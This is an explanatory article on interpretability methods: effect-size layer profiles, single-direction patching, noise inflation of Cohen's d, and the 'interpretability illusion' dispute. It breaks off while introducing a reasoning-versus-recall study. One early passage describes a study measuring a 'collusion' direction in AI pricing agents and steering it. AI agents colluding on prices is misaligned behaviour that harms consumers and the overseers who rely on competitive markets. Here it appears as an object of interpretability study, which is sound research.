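# Effect-size profiles and single-direction patching as tests of where a transformer reasons

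## What the two tests measure

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, often combine two measurements to find where a language model carries out some kind of processing, such as reasoning. An effect-size profile shows how much the model's internal activity at each layer differs between reasoning inputs and other inputs. In single-direction patching, researchers change one narrow part of that activity at a chosen layer and measure how much the output changes. How they build the two measurements determines whether they can conclude that the model reasons at a layer when the profile peaks there and a patch there changes the output. It also determines whether they can conclude that a layer is unimportant when a patch there barely changes the output.

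### Layers, the residual stream and directions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Most current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens' vectors, and a small feed-forward network (MLP), which works on each vector separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each token's vector as a shared channel, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds its results to. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score, or logit, for each possible next token.

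Each layer adds to the stream, so the vector at layer 20 is the token's starting vector plus everything the first 20 layers have added at that token. Elhage and colleagues note that once a layer has written information, it persists unless another layer deletes it.

An activation is the vector at a given layer and token position. Its individual numbers have no special status, since one could rotate the whole space and adjust the model's weights to match without changing the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore look for directions. A direction is a unit vector v in activation space, meant to represent one property. The projection of an activation h onto v is the dot product v·h, which measures how far h extends along v.

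The idea that models encode properties in this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites a wide range of work in its favour. The hypothesis allows for subspaces of several dimensions, and a single direction is the simplest case. Some properties seem to need more than one dimension. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) cites earlier findings that certain temporal concepts form circles in activation space, which independent one-dimensional features cannot reproduce. A direction labelled "reasoning" may therefore capture only part of what the label names.

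### Building a layer profile

A layer profile starts from two sets of inputs, A and B, that should differ in only one property. Few pairs of sets fully meet this requirement. If the reasoning prompts in set A are longer than those in set B, or contain more digits, the resulting direction will partly measure length or digits. The researcher chooses a token position, often the last token of the prompt, runs the model on every input, and stores the activations at all layers.

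*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper on AI agents that set prices, applies this procedure to collusion instead of reasoning. The agents ran on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model with 28 layers and 3,584 numbers in each activation, and played a simulated pricing game. The researchers took the 50 periods with the highest expected profit gain as examples of collusion and the 50 with the lowest as examples of competition. They averaged the activations over all tokens of the model's written chain of thought instead of picking one token.

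The calculation at each layer then has three steps:

1. Subtract the average activation on set B from the average on set A, and scale the result to length one. This is the mean-difference direction v.
2. Project activations from both sets onto v, which leaves one number per input.
3. Compute Cohen's d, the difference between the two group means in units of their pooled standard deviation:

d = (mean of A − mean of B) / s, where s = √{[(n_A − 1)s_A² + (n_B − 1)s_B²] / (n_A + n_B − 2)}

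Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of inputs in sets A and B, and s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of their projections. If the projections average 9 in set A and 5 in set B, with a standard deviation of 2 in both, then d = 2. The layer profile is a plot of d against depth, and the peak layer is the layer where d is highest.

The inputs in step 2 should be held out from step 1. Otherwise d can be very large even when the groups don't differ. Suppose that both groups of 50 activations come from the same distribution, with independent and equal variation in all 3,584 coordinates. Their averages still differ by chance, and the mean-difference direction points along that chance difference. If the same activations are then measured along this direction, the group averages are about √(2 × 3,584 / 50) ≈ 12 standard deviations apart. On held-out inputs, the expected difference is zero. Real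 activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, which reduces the inflation, but the formula still gives about 1.4 with equal variation along only 50 directions.

Step 1 also needs repeating at every layer, because the direction changes with depth. Henry's companion paper, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), compared the mean-difference directions at the start and end of the ranges of layers over which concepts become separable. Their average cosine was 0.285, which corresponds to an angle of more than 70 degrees. The values of d at layers 10 and 20 in one profile may therefore measure separation along quite different axes.

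### How large is a given d?

Cohen's d becomes easier to interpret after conversion into an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen member of A has a higher projection than a randomly chosen member of B. A value of 0.5 means that the projection is no better than a coin toss, and 1 means perfect separation. For normally distributed groups, Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, derive the relation

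AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The √2 arises because the researcher compares two random draws. With equal variances, the difference between them has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2, both in units of the common standard deviation. The share of area that the two distributions have in common is 2Φ(−|d|/2).

| Cohen's d | AUROC | Overlap of the distributions |
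|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 62% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 32% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 13% |

Once d reaches about 3, the projection already separates the two sets of inputs almost perfectly. A further climb from 3 to 6 across layers barely improves the sorting, even though it looks large on a plot.

The labels "small", "medium" and "large" are little help in interpreting d. In *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, Lakens (2013) gives the usual benchmarks as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, but calls them arbitrary. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) sets the threshold for a large effect at 1.0. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) used d to rank candidate reasoning features from sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, few of them active at once. The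 top 100 features in each configuration had a mean d between 0.675 and 1.043. By the formula above, the ends of that range correspond to AUROCs of only about 0.68 and 0.77.

That conversion is rough, because a feature that is usually zero does not follow a normal distribution. In *Not normal*, Perugini, Calignano and Pastore (2026) simulated groups with skewed distributions and unequal variances. Cohen's d still estimated the standardised difference in means accurately, but the probabilities and overlaps derived from it were substantially biased. For skewed projections, it is safer to compute the AUROC directly by counting how often a member of A exceeds a member of B.

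Sampling error matters too, especially for the claim that one particular layer is the peak. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the standard error of d as

SE = √[(n_A + n_B)/(n_A n_B) + d²/(2(n_A + n_B))]

With 50 inputs in each set and a d of 2, the standard error is about 0.24, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 2.5. A neighbouring layer with a d of 1.8 could easily have the higher d in a new sample. The intervals alone are not enough to judge how reliable the ranking is, because every layer processes the same inputs and the errors at neighbouring layers tend to be correlated. A researcher can resample the inputs many times, recompute the profile each time and count how often each layer has the largest d.

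### Pooled and paired d

Many experiments present the same question twice with different instructions. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *StateSwap*, for instance, asked models either for the correct options of a multiple-choice question or for the incorrect ones. With such pairs, one can compute a paired d, the mean of the within-pair differences divided by the standard deviation of those differences. If both sets have the same standard deviation, the two forms of d are related by

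d_paired = d_pooled / √(2(1 − ρ))

where ρ is the correlation between the two projections in a pair. The two forms agree at ρ = 0.5. At ρ = 0.98, which is plausible for two prompts that share nearly all their words, the denominator is 0.2 and the paired d is five times the pooled d.

Lakens illustrates the gap with ten ratings of each of two films. If different people rated each film, the ratings give a pooled d of 1.13. If the same ten people rated both films, and their ratings of the two correlate at 0.726, the same ratings give a paired d of 1.50.

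A pooled d measures how well the projection identifies the class of a new prompt whose partner is unknown. A paired d measures how consistently changing the instruction shifts the projection for a given question. Both are legitimate, but a paired profile can have a peak that a pooled one lacks. Suppose the pooled d is 1 at two layers, while ρ is 0.5 at one and 0.98 at the other. The paired d is then 1 and 5, and the peak comes entirely from the difference in correlation. Readers cannot tell which form was used if a report gives only "Cohen's d", and the AUROC formula above applies only to the pooled form.

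### Patching, steering and ablation

A profile records how activations correlate with labels. To find out whether an activation affects the answer, a researcher has to change that activation. Makelov and colleagues illustrate the basic procedure with a model that completes sentences about landmarks. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores one component's activation, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activation with the stored one. If the model now answers Paris instead of Rome, the component probably matters for recalling the location.

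The run that supplies the activation is the donor run, and the run that receives it is the recipient run. A whole-state patch replaces the recipient's entire activation h at one layer and token position with the donor's activation at the same point. A single-direction patch replaces only the component along v:

h' = h + [v·(h_donor − h)]v

The term in square brackets is the donor's projection minus the recipient's. Adding that amount of v gives the recipient the donor's projection and leaves the components orthogonal to v unchanged. In two dimensions, let v = (0.6, 0.8), h = (1, 2) and h_donor = (4, 3). The projections are 2.2 and 4.8, the difference is 2.6, and the patched activation is (2.56, 4.08). Its projection now matches the donor's, but the vector still differs from (4, 3). In the 3,584-dimensional space of the pricing agents' model, such a patch would leave the 3,583 dimensions orthogonal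 to v unchanged.

Researchers commonly report the result as the fraction of the gap between the two runs that the patch closes. This is the output after the patch minus the recipient's normal output, divided by the donor's output minus the recipient's normal output. For example, if the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one is −2 in the recipient run and +2 in the donor run, a patch that raises the recipient's value to −1.6 closes a tenth of the gap.

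Steering adds a chosen multiple of the direction and needs no donor. In the collusion study, the researchers added v at layer 18 while the model generated text, with multipliers from −50 to +50. A single-direction patch sets the projection to a value that a real input produced, whereas steering can push it well beyond the values real inputs produce. Ablating a direction sets the projection to zero, and ablating a component or a layer removes its whole contribution.

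| Intervention | New activation | What a change in the output indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-state patch | h' = h_donor | The donor's full activation at this point is sufficient to move the output |
| Single-direction patch | h' = h + [v·(h_donor − h)]v | The donor's component along v is sufficient |
| Steering | h' = h + m v | A push of size m along v is sufficient |
| Ablation of a direction | h' = h − (v·h)v | The component along v was necessary for the normal output |

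"Sufficient" here means sufficient in combination with the rest of the recipient run. Copying a component's value from a reasoning run into a non-reasoning run tests whether the component is sufficient to produce reasoning. Copying in the other direction replaces the component's usual value in the reasoning run, so a fall in accuracy is evidence that the component is necessary, as in ablation.

According to Makelov and colleagues, a single-direction patch can work only if the two runs differ in their projection on v and v is causally connected to the output. They also show that a patch may succeed by activating a pathway that is dormant in ordinary runs, so even a strong effect does not prove that the model normally uses the direction.

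A random-direction control repeats the intervention along randomly chosen directions. Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, applied it to a transformer image classifier. The study trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, to estimate how far away each part of a picture was. Ablating the probe's direction at layer 8 raised the probe's error by 83%, while ablating random directions left it almost unchanged. This error measures the probe's estimates, not the classifier's answers, so the result shows more about what the probe relies on than about what the model uses.

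A random-direction patch is a fairer control when it is scaled to change the activation by the same length as the patch being tested. In 3,584 dimensions, a random direction typically captures only about 1/√3,584, or 1.7%, of the length of the difference between donor and recipient. Without scaling, the random patch therefore changes the activation very little, and almost any chosen direction will look better by comparison.

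### Three meanings of "where"

According to Henry, the dominant practice in interpretability is to extract a concept at the single "best layer", where the two classes are furthest apart. The inference examined here goes further by treating the peak in effect size d as the place where the model reasons, and a successful patch at that layer as confirmation. "Where" can mean where information is readable, where the model computes it, or where changing it alters the answer.

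The layer profile measures only readability. Because the residual stream keeps what earlier layers wrote, a property that layer 8 computes may still be readable at layer 20, and may even be easier to read there. For example, if the gap between the group means stays at 4 units while the standard deviation within the groups falls from 4 to 2, d doubles from 1 to 2. Henry's measure of separation, a relative of d that divides by the total spread of the activations, often has several peaks for one concept, which makes it harder to defend a single "best layer" even for readability.

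Locating the computation requires measuring what each layer adds, or what the model loses without that layer's contribution. The computation may span several layers. Sanghavi patched the distance direction at one layer of the image model and measured the effect on probes at later layers. If the model only carried the signal forward, the effect should have persisted almost in full. Instead, 76% of the effect remained one layer after patches in the middle layers, and less than 5% remained within two layers of patches in the early layers. Sanghavi takes this as evidence that the model partly recomputes the signal at each layer.

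Patching tests where changing an activation changes the answer. The result depends as much on the readout, which is how later layers turn that activation into an effect on the output, as on the patched layer itself. A whole-state patch at layer 15 copies everything the first 15 layers added at that token, so its success does not single out layer 15 as the place of computation. A weak effect from a single-direction patch at layer 15 shows that changing one component at one token position was not enough to change the answer much. It does not show what the activation's other dimensions contribute, or what the model does at other tokens and in neighboring layers.

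## A calculated example of strong separation and a weak patch

A direction can separate two sets of inputs almost perfectly and still have little influence on the output. A small invented network shows how. Its activation has two coordinates, h₁ and h₂. On axis 1, reasoning inputs average +3 and other inputs average −3, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, so d along axis 1 is 6. The output is

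y = 0.1h₁ + 2h₂

Suppose the donor, a reasoning run, is 6 higher than the recipient on axis 1 and 4 higher on axis 2. A whole-state patch moves the output by 0.1 × 6 + 2 × 4 = 8.6. A single-direction patch along axis 1 moves it by 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, which is about 7% of the whole-state effect.

Cohen's d depends on the means and standard deviations of the projections, not on the readout weights. If the first weight were 10 instead of 0.1, d would still be 6, but the patch along axis 1 would move the output by 60.

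Trained networks also contain directions that are easy to read but have little effect on the output. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) calls a direction causally inert if exchanging its coordinate between inputs barely changes the network's output, and calls an inert direction "dead weight" if a probe relies heavily on it. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examined recurrent networks that solve Sudoku, mazes and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Linear probes could read many task variables from the networks' internal states, but ablating the probes' directions had about as much effect as ablating random directions, and much less than intervening on the full states. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, cite a similar case in a language model. The moral framing of a prompt was linearly readable but nearly orthogonal to the readout direction for the model's judgments,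 and had no measurable effect on those judgments.

### Why the average patch may not be weak

The figure of 7% comes from one pair of runs, and an average over many pairs can look quite different. Let Δ be the donor's activation minus the recipient's, and let w be the weights with which the output reads the activation. For one pair, the two effects are

whole-state patch: w·Δ

single-direction patch: (w·v)(v·Δ)

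The average of Δ over all pairs is the difference m between the class means. If v is exactly the mean-difference direction, then m = |m|v, and both effects average |m|(w·v). So with a linear readout, patching along v alone has the same average effect as patching the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove a version of this result for networks in general. Their version holds to first order, with the output approximated as a linear function of the change in the activation, and requires all pairs to share one readout direction.

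In the invented network, axis 1 is the mean-difference direction only if the differences on axis 2 average to zero. If the donor is 4 higher on axis 2 in half of the pairs and 4 lower in the other half, the whole-state effects are 8.6 and −7.4. Their average is 0.6, the same as the effect of the patch along axis 1. If the donor is 4 higher in every pair, the mean-difference direction becomes (6, 4)/√52, or about (0.83, 0.55), and a patch along it moves the output by the full whole-state effect of 8.6.

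Measurements in trained models come fairly close to this equality. Tanyel and Ayvaz patched mean-difference directions at thousands of combinations of layer and token position in six language models with up to a billion parameters. The single-direction effects added up to 0.88 times the whole-state effects, excluding one family of tasks, in which an input's class does not determine its answer.

A much weaker average effect therefore needs a further explanation. The decisive content may differ from problem to problem and so average out of the direction. The researcher may have taken the direction from another layer or dataset. The readout may be nonlinear, or the model may also store the information at other layers or token positions.

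Problem-specific content matters most when researchers score each patch by how far it moves the output towards the donor's answer. Suppose that the problems in the invented network have yes-or-no answers, that y is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", and that h₂ is +2 for "yes" and −2 for "no". Both groups contain equal numbers of "yes" and "no" problems, so their means on axis 2 are equal and the mean-difference direction is axis 1. Every donor has the opposite answer to its recipient. When the donor's answer is "yes", the whole-state patch moves the output 8.6 towards it, and the patch along axis 1 moves it 0.6. When the donor's answer is "no", the whole-state patch scores 7.4 and the patch along axis 1 scores −0.6, because the increase in h₁ still moves the output towards "yes". The average score is 8 for the whole-state patch and zero for the patch along axis 1.

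The averages are not equal here because the activation enters the score with opposite signs in the two kinds of pair. The same can happen with real reasoning tasks. A mean-difference direction captures what the reasoning inputs have in common, which does not include the answers to individual problems. The direction could be a good marker of reasoning and still contain almost nothing that determines whether the model answers 12 or 14.

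### Directions at an angle

The effect lost by patching along a direction from elsewhere is easiest to calculate when the output depends linearly on the state's component along the direction in which the classes differ, and on nothing else. Let u be a unit vector at an angle φ to that direction. The difference between donor and recipient along u is only cos φ times their full difference. The patch adds this amount along u, and only a fraction cos φ of what it adds lies along the direction that affects the output. The patch therefore produces a fraction cos² φ of the whole-state effect, which is 81% for a cosine of 0.9, 49% for 0.7, and 9% for 0.3.

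Such cosines are realistic. Henry found an average of 0.285 between mean-difference directions at different depths, which would correspond to 8%. A researcher who builds a direction at the peak layer and patches it at a distant layer could therefore lose most of the effect even if the distant layer is just as important.

The cos² rule no longer holds when the class difference and the readout point in different directions. The share is then

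(cosine between u and the difference) × (cosine between u and the readout) / (cosine between the difference and the readout)

Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the angle between the class difference and the readout at the output of the last layer, on tasks with two possible answers. The median was 79.7 degrees, so most of the change in the activation was orthogonal to the readout. At that angle, patching a direction with a cosine of 0.3 to the class difference can produce anywhere from −148% to 166% of the whole-state effect, depending on the direction's angle to the readout. This cosine is therefore a poor guide to the strength of a patch unless the researcher also knows the readout.

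### Copies and nonlinear readouts

Redundancy can hide an effect completely. Suppose that the network stores the same value in two places, a and b, and that both copies are 6 in reasoning runs and 0 in other runs. How much a patch to one copy changes the output depends on how the network combines them:

| Output | Raise one copy from 0 to 6 | Raise both | Lower one copy from 6 to 0 | Lower both |
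|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a and b | +3 | +6 | −3 | −6 |
| Maximum of a and b | +6 | +6 | 0 | −6 |
| Minimum of a and b | 0 | +6 | −6 | −6 |

When the two copies are combined by taking their maximum, patching a non-reasoning value into one copy in a reasoning run changes nothing, because the other copy still holds 6. The output changes only if both copies are patched. But patching a reasoning value into one copy in a non-reasoning run has the full effect. Tests of necessity and sufficiency therefore give opposite results for the same copy, and both are correct. With the minimum, the pattern reverses.

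The effect of a patch also depends on where the copies are. If both are in the same activation, a whole-state patch changes both, and so does a patch along the mean-difference direction, because that direction has equal components on the two axes. If they are at different token positions, even a whole-state patch at one position leaves the other copy in place. Makelov and colleagues mention this possibility, and also that backup components, normally inactive on the task, may take over after an intervention.

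A nonlinear readout can weaken a patch without any duplication. Suppose the output is the product h₁h₂, with the recipient at (−3, 0) and the donor at (3, 4). The whole-state patch raises the output from 0 to 12. Patching only axis 1 gives (3, 0), and the output stays at 0, because axis 1 affects the output only when axis 2 is nonzero.

### How noise and dimension inflate d

The examples so far take the value of d as given, but d can itself be mostly noise, as in the earlier example with 3,584 coordinates. The formula behind that example follows from the variance of the group averages. With n inputs per group and a variance of 1 along each of p independent axes, each coordinate of the difference between the averages has a variance of 2/n. The squared length of this chance difference therefore averages 2p/n, while the standard deviation within the groups stays near 1. On the inputs that produced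 the direction, this gives

d ≈ √(2p/n)

The standard error from *In-Context Neurofeedback* does not reveal the problem. At the earlier example's d of 12, it is 0.87, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 10.3 to 13.7. But this standard error applies to a direction fixed in advance, and here the direction comes from the same inputs used to calculate d.

With a suitable p, the same formula covers real activations, whose variance differs from axis to axis. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal axes, the squared length of the chance difference averages 2Σλ/n, and the variance within the groups along it is roughly Σλ²/Σλ. Dividing the first by the second gives 2p/n again, with

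p = (Σλ)²/Σλ²

This quantity is the participation ratio, a common estimate of effective dimension. It equals the number of axes if all have the same variance, and it approaches 1 if one axis has nearly all the variance. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, measured it in four models while studying refusal and moral judgment. It was low at the decision token (a control token such as the one just before the model's reply) and higher in the text of the user's request. The last column shows the formula's results for some of these measurements, with 50 inputs in each group.

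| Activations | Participation ratio | d on pure noise |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, decision token | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, decision token | 14.7 | 0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mean over the request | 26.7 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, last token of the request | 97.3 | 2.0 |

The inflation is much smaller than with thousands of independent axes, but a d of 2.0 would still count as very large by the usual benchmarks. The profile of d across layers can therefore track dimension. If the participation ratio rises from 10 in the early layers to 97 in the middle and then falls back to 10, pure noise produces a d that rises from 0.6 to 2.0 and falls again.

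Rescaling the activations also changes the noise level. In some models, a few coordinates have enormous values, known as massive activations. Reblitz-Richardson found one coordinate that accounted for 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B and one that accounted for 32% in Llama-3.1-8B. Scaling every coordinate to a standard deviation of 1 raised the participation ratio from 1.0 to 39 in Qwen and from 1.5 to 89 in Llama. With 50 inputs in each group, the expected d on noise would rise from about 0.2 in both models to 1.2 in Qwen and 1.9 in Llama.

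Noise can also produce a high d and a weak patch at the same time. Let D be the true standardised difference between the groups, with equal variation along p axes. The estimated direction is then the true direction plus a chance component at nearly a right angle to it. The consequences are approximately:

- on the inputs that produced the direction, d = √(D² + 2p/n)
- on held-out inputs, d = D²/√(D² + 2p/n)
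- on new pairs, the share of the whole-state effect that a patch passes on is D²/(D² + 2p/n), if the output reads the true direction

When the true difference is 2 and each group has 50 inputs, d with 97 axes is 2.8 on the original inputs and 1.4 on held-out ones, and the patch passes on 51% of the effect. With 4,096 axes, d is 13.0 on the original inputs but 0.3 on held-out ones, and the patch passes on 2%. A researcher who measured d only on the original inputs would see a very large separation and conclude from the weak patch that the layer is unimportant. The output does depend on the true difference, but the estimated direction captures little of it.

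Held-out inputs remove the spurious separation from the profile but do not correct the direction. Another remedy is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole calculation at every layer, which gives the profile that noise alone would produce. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses such a control alongside a random direction with the same covariance as the activations. The random direction tests whether any typical direction affects the readout, but only the shuffled labels test whether the fitting procedure could have produced the result.

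Shuffled-label tests can mislead when the measure is standardised. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compared the activity of sparse-autoencoder features on two sets of texts. When the researchers divided the differences by their standard deviation, the statistic was larger under random labels than under the real ones, because reconstruction noise dominated the standard deviation. They switched to the raw difference, and the largest real value was 31.55, against an average of 1.43 under shuffled labels. None of 200 shuffles reached the real value. In a layer profile, however, raw differences are hard to compare across layers because the size of activations changes with depth. The safest comparison is between each layer's d and the shuffled values at the same layer.

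Measures of similarity between networks have the same weakness. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) showed that scores on centred kernel alignment, a widely used measure, rose with dimension even when the representations were pure noise. After calibration against a noise baseline, the scores stayed at zero.

### The largest d that any direction can reach

A low d along the mean-difference direction does not rule out a strong separation in the same layer. If both groups have the covariance matrix Σ, the largest d over all directions is the Mahalanobis distance,

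D = √(mᵀΣ⁻¹m)

Only the direction Σ⁻¹m reaches it. This is the direction that linear discriminant analysis finds, and it gives less weight to axes on which the inputs vary widely. The mean-difference direction ignores the variation and reaches only

d = mᵀm/√(mᵀΣm)

The d along the mean-difference direction equals the Mahalanobis distance if the variation is the same in all directions, but it can be much smaller otherwise. Suppose that the class means differ by 4 on axis 1 and by 1 on axis 2, with standard deviations of 4 and 0.25 and no correlation. The axes have d values of 1 and 4, and the Mahalanobis distance is √17, or about 4.1. The mean-difference direction lies mostly along axis 1, where the means differ more, and has a d of only 1.06. This corresponds to an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.998 for the best direction. A profile along the mean-difference direction would therefore show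 moderate separation at a layer where another direction separates the classes almost perfectly.

Massive activations can act like axis 1 in this example. Reblitz-Richardson found that in Qwen2.5-7B they made mean-difference directions from different moral datasets more alike, raising the cosine similarity to 0.90 in one case. A peak in an effect-size profile may depend more on one outlying coordinate than on the property under study.

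Switching to the direction with the highest d, which best identifies an input's class, does not necessarily give a better patch. If the output in this example is h₁ + h₂, patching the whole state moves it by 5 on average, and so does patching along the mean-difference direction. Patching along the direction with the highest d moves it by only about 1.1, or 22% as much, because this direction has a very small component along axis 1.

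Estimating the Mahalanobis distance also requires many inputs. With 100 inputs and 4,096 dimensions, there are directions along which every input in one group has the same value and every input in the other group shares a different value. Along these directions, the standard deviation within the groups is zero and d is infinite, even with random labels. Researchers therefore must regularise the covariance matrix and measure d on held-out inputs.

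### Strong patches where the whole state has no effect

The opposite error is to find a strong effect at a place the network does not use. Makelov and colleagues showed how a single-direction patch can change the output even when a whole-state patch at the same place has no effect. Their construction combines two orthogonal directions. One is causally disconnected, meaning it varies with the input but does not affect the output. The other is dormant, meaning it could change the output but does not vary with the input.

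In two dimensions, let the output be 2h₂, with the recipient at (−3, 0) and the donor at (3, 0). Axis 1 is disconnected and axis 2 is dormant. Patching the whole state leaves the output at 0, as does patching along either axis. The direction halfway between the axes is v = (1, 1)/√2. The projections of donor and recipient on v differ by 6/√2, so patching along v adds (3, 3) to the recipient. The new activation is (0, 3), and the output rises to 6. The difference on axis 1 determines the size of the change, but v splits that change equally between the two axes, so the patch also moves the recipient along axis 2, where neither run had any activity.

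A patch along the remaining direction, (1, −1)/√2, adds (3, −3) and moves the output by −6. The two effects add up to zero, which is the effect of the whole-state patch. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to first order, the effects of patching orthogonal parts of an activation always add up to the effect of patching all of it. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if patching the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

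Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 Small. In their task, the model reads that Mary and John went to a store and should complete "John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Earlier research had traced the solution to attention heads. Some heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which of the two positions holds the repeated name, and later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these heads and appeared to contribute very little.

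The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces the desired output. They patched between sentences with the two names in opposite order and measured how much of the correct name's logit lead disappeared. At 100% the lead was gone, and above 100% the wrong name was ahead. They then removed the disconnected part of each direction. For the MLP, this is the part that the output weights map to zero. For the residual stream, they approximated it as the part that the three main name-copying heads cannot read in their queries.

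| Place of the patch | Whole activation | Trained direction | Trained direction without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, patching along the trained direction removed almost half of the lead, while patching the whole activation slightly increased it. Most of the direction's effect vanished without the disconnected part, although that part had no effect by itself. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects, and the researchers concluded that the direction there was faithful to the model's computation.

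Makelov and colleagues considered another explanation of the MLP result, that the layer might contain two meaningful signals that normally cancel, like the effects of 6 and −6 in the invented network. They thought this unlikely, partly because DAS could find an even stronger direction after they replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices. Since DAS can find such a direction in a random layer, finding one in the trained layer is little evidence of what that layer has learned.

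### The dispute over the word "illusion"

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reproduced the main numbers but rejected the interpretation. The trained direction in the MLP changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with about 70% in the residual stream. They regarded 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure. A large percentage change in logits can also be trivial in practice. If the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, its lead is halved but the prediction stays the same.

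That objection is weaker for this experiment, because the average lead was about 3.5 logits, or odds of 33 to 1. Three components with effects of this size would together reverse the prediction, and Makelov and colleagues point out that several components often contribute to the same signal. Their claim also depends only on a difference between the trained direction and the whole activation, and a change from −8% to 46.7% is hard to dismiss.

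Wu and colleagues make a stronger case about a second experiment, on factual recall. The original study trained a direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. That direction may do no more than return the donor's answer. It would probably fail on other facts, so its success is weak evidence about how the model recalls them.

Wu and colleagues also challenge the test that removes the disconnected part, using a toy network from the original paper. The network turns an input x into the activation (x, 0, x) and reads it with weights (0, 2, 1), so the output equals x. The third coordinate carries the signal to the output, but they calculate that the direction (0, 0, 1) keeps only 20% of its effect without its disconnected part, so it counts as an illusion under this test.

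The 20% depends on leaving the remaining vector, (0, 0.4, 0.2), at its reduced length. If it is scaled back to length one, it has the full effect. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling should make the drop larger, but here it does the opposite. Even with rescaling, the test cannot distinguish the two directions in the toy network, because the suspicious direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, leaves a vector that also points along (0, 2, 1) and also has the full effect once rescaled. GPT-2's MLP writes to 768 dimensions instead of one, so the test can distinguish directions there.

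Wu and colleagues and Makelov and colleagues still disagree about what counts as an explanation. Wu and colleagues regard such effects as facts about how information is distributed across a network, and a confirmed example would, in their view, be "evidence of latent causal structure". Makelov and colleagues concede that the label depends on the choice of axes in their toy network, since a rotation makes the suspicious direction look like the faithful one. They argue that in real models such a rotation would have to mix MLP layers with other components, which seem to have different functions.

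Later work has focused less on the label and more on when these effects arise. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) argues that its patches are reliable mainly because it chose subspaces for their independence from each other rather than their effect on the output, and because it patched the residual stream, as the original paper recommends. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examined how interventions push activations away from those that real inputs produce. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, it separates harmless departures, which do not affect behaviour, from pernicious ones, which activate hidden pathways.

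The measurements by Tanyel and Ayvaz support choosing directions without regard to their effect, but cast doubt on the protection that the residual stream offers. In the six smaller models, they trained DAS directions at 18,221 places in the residual stream. At 16,489 of them, the trained direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole-state patch. The trained direction also changed the output at 4,300 places where whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the change that replacing the entire input would cause. About three quarters of their total came through attention, with the patched vector making later heads attend more to a place that would otherwise have received little attention. When they trained the directions to match the whole-state effect instead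 of maximising the desired answer, most of the excess disappeared.

They leave open whether the excess is an illusion or latent structure. Their comparison shows how much of an effect the network itself produces at a given place. Even the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 has a larger effect (140.7%) than the network itself produces (123.6%).

Mean-difference directions are less prone to this error because nobody trains them to have a large effect, but it can still occur if their angle is wrong. Tanyel and Ayvaz also patched along the average readout gradient, the direction in which the output responds most strongly, and obtained 0.93 times the whole-state effect in total. The direction halfway between this gradient and the mean difference gave 2.11 times the whole-state effect without any training. A direction taken from another layer or dataset could have a similar tilt by accident. Comparing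 its effect with that of a whole-state patch at the same layer and token position would reveal the excess.

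## A direction said to separate reasoning from recall

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied the mean-difference method to reasoning. They hypothesised that one direction switches a language model between two modes. With a high projection on that direction, the model solves problems by general rules and copes with new versions of familiar problems, while with a low projection it relies on memorised examples and fails when the details change. Research in 2024 on why chat models refuse harmful requests had made this single-direction approach prominent.

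### Sorting the questions

The researchers studied LLaMA3-8B, Gemma2-9B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and OLMo2-7B, each as a base model and in a version with further training to follow instructions. The questions came from five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Content | Group |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School maths word problems | Reasoning |
| MGSM | Translations of such problems into ten languages | Reasoning |
| PopQA | Facts about people, places and other entities | Recall |
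| C-Eval, humanities part | Chinese exam questions | Recall |
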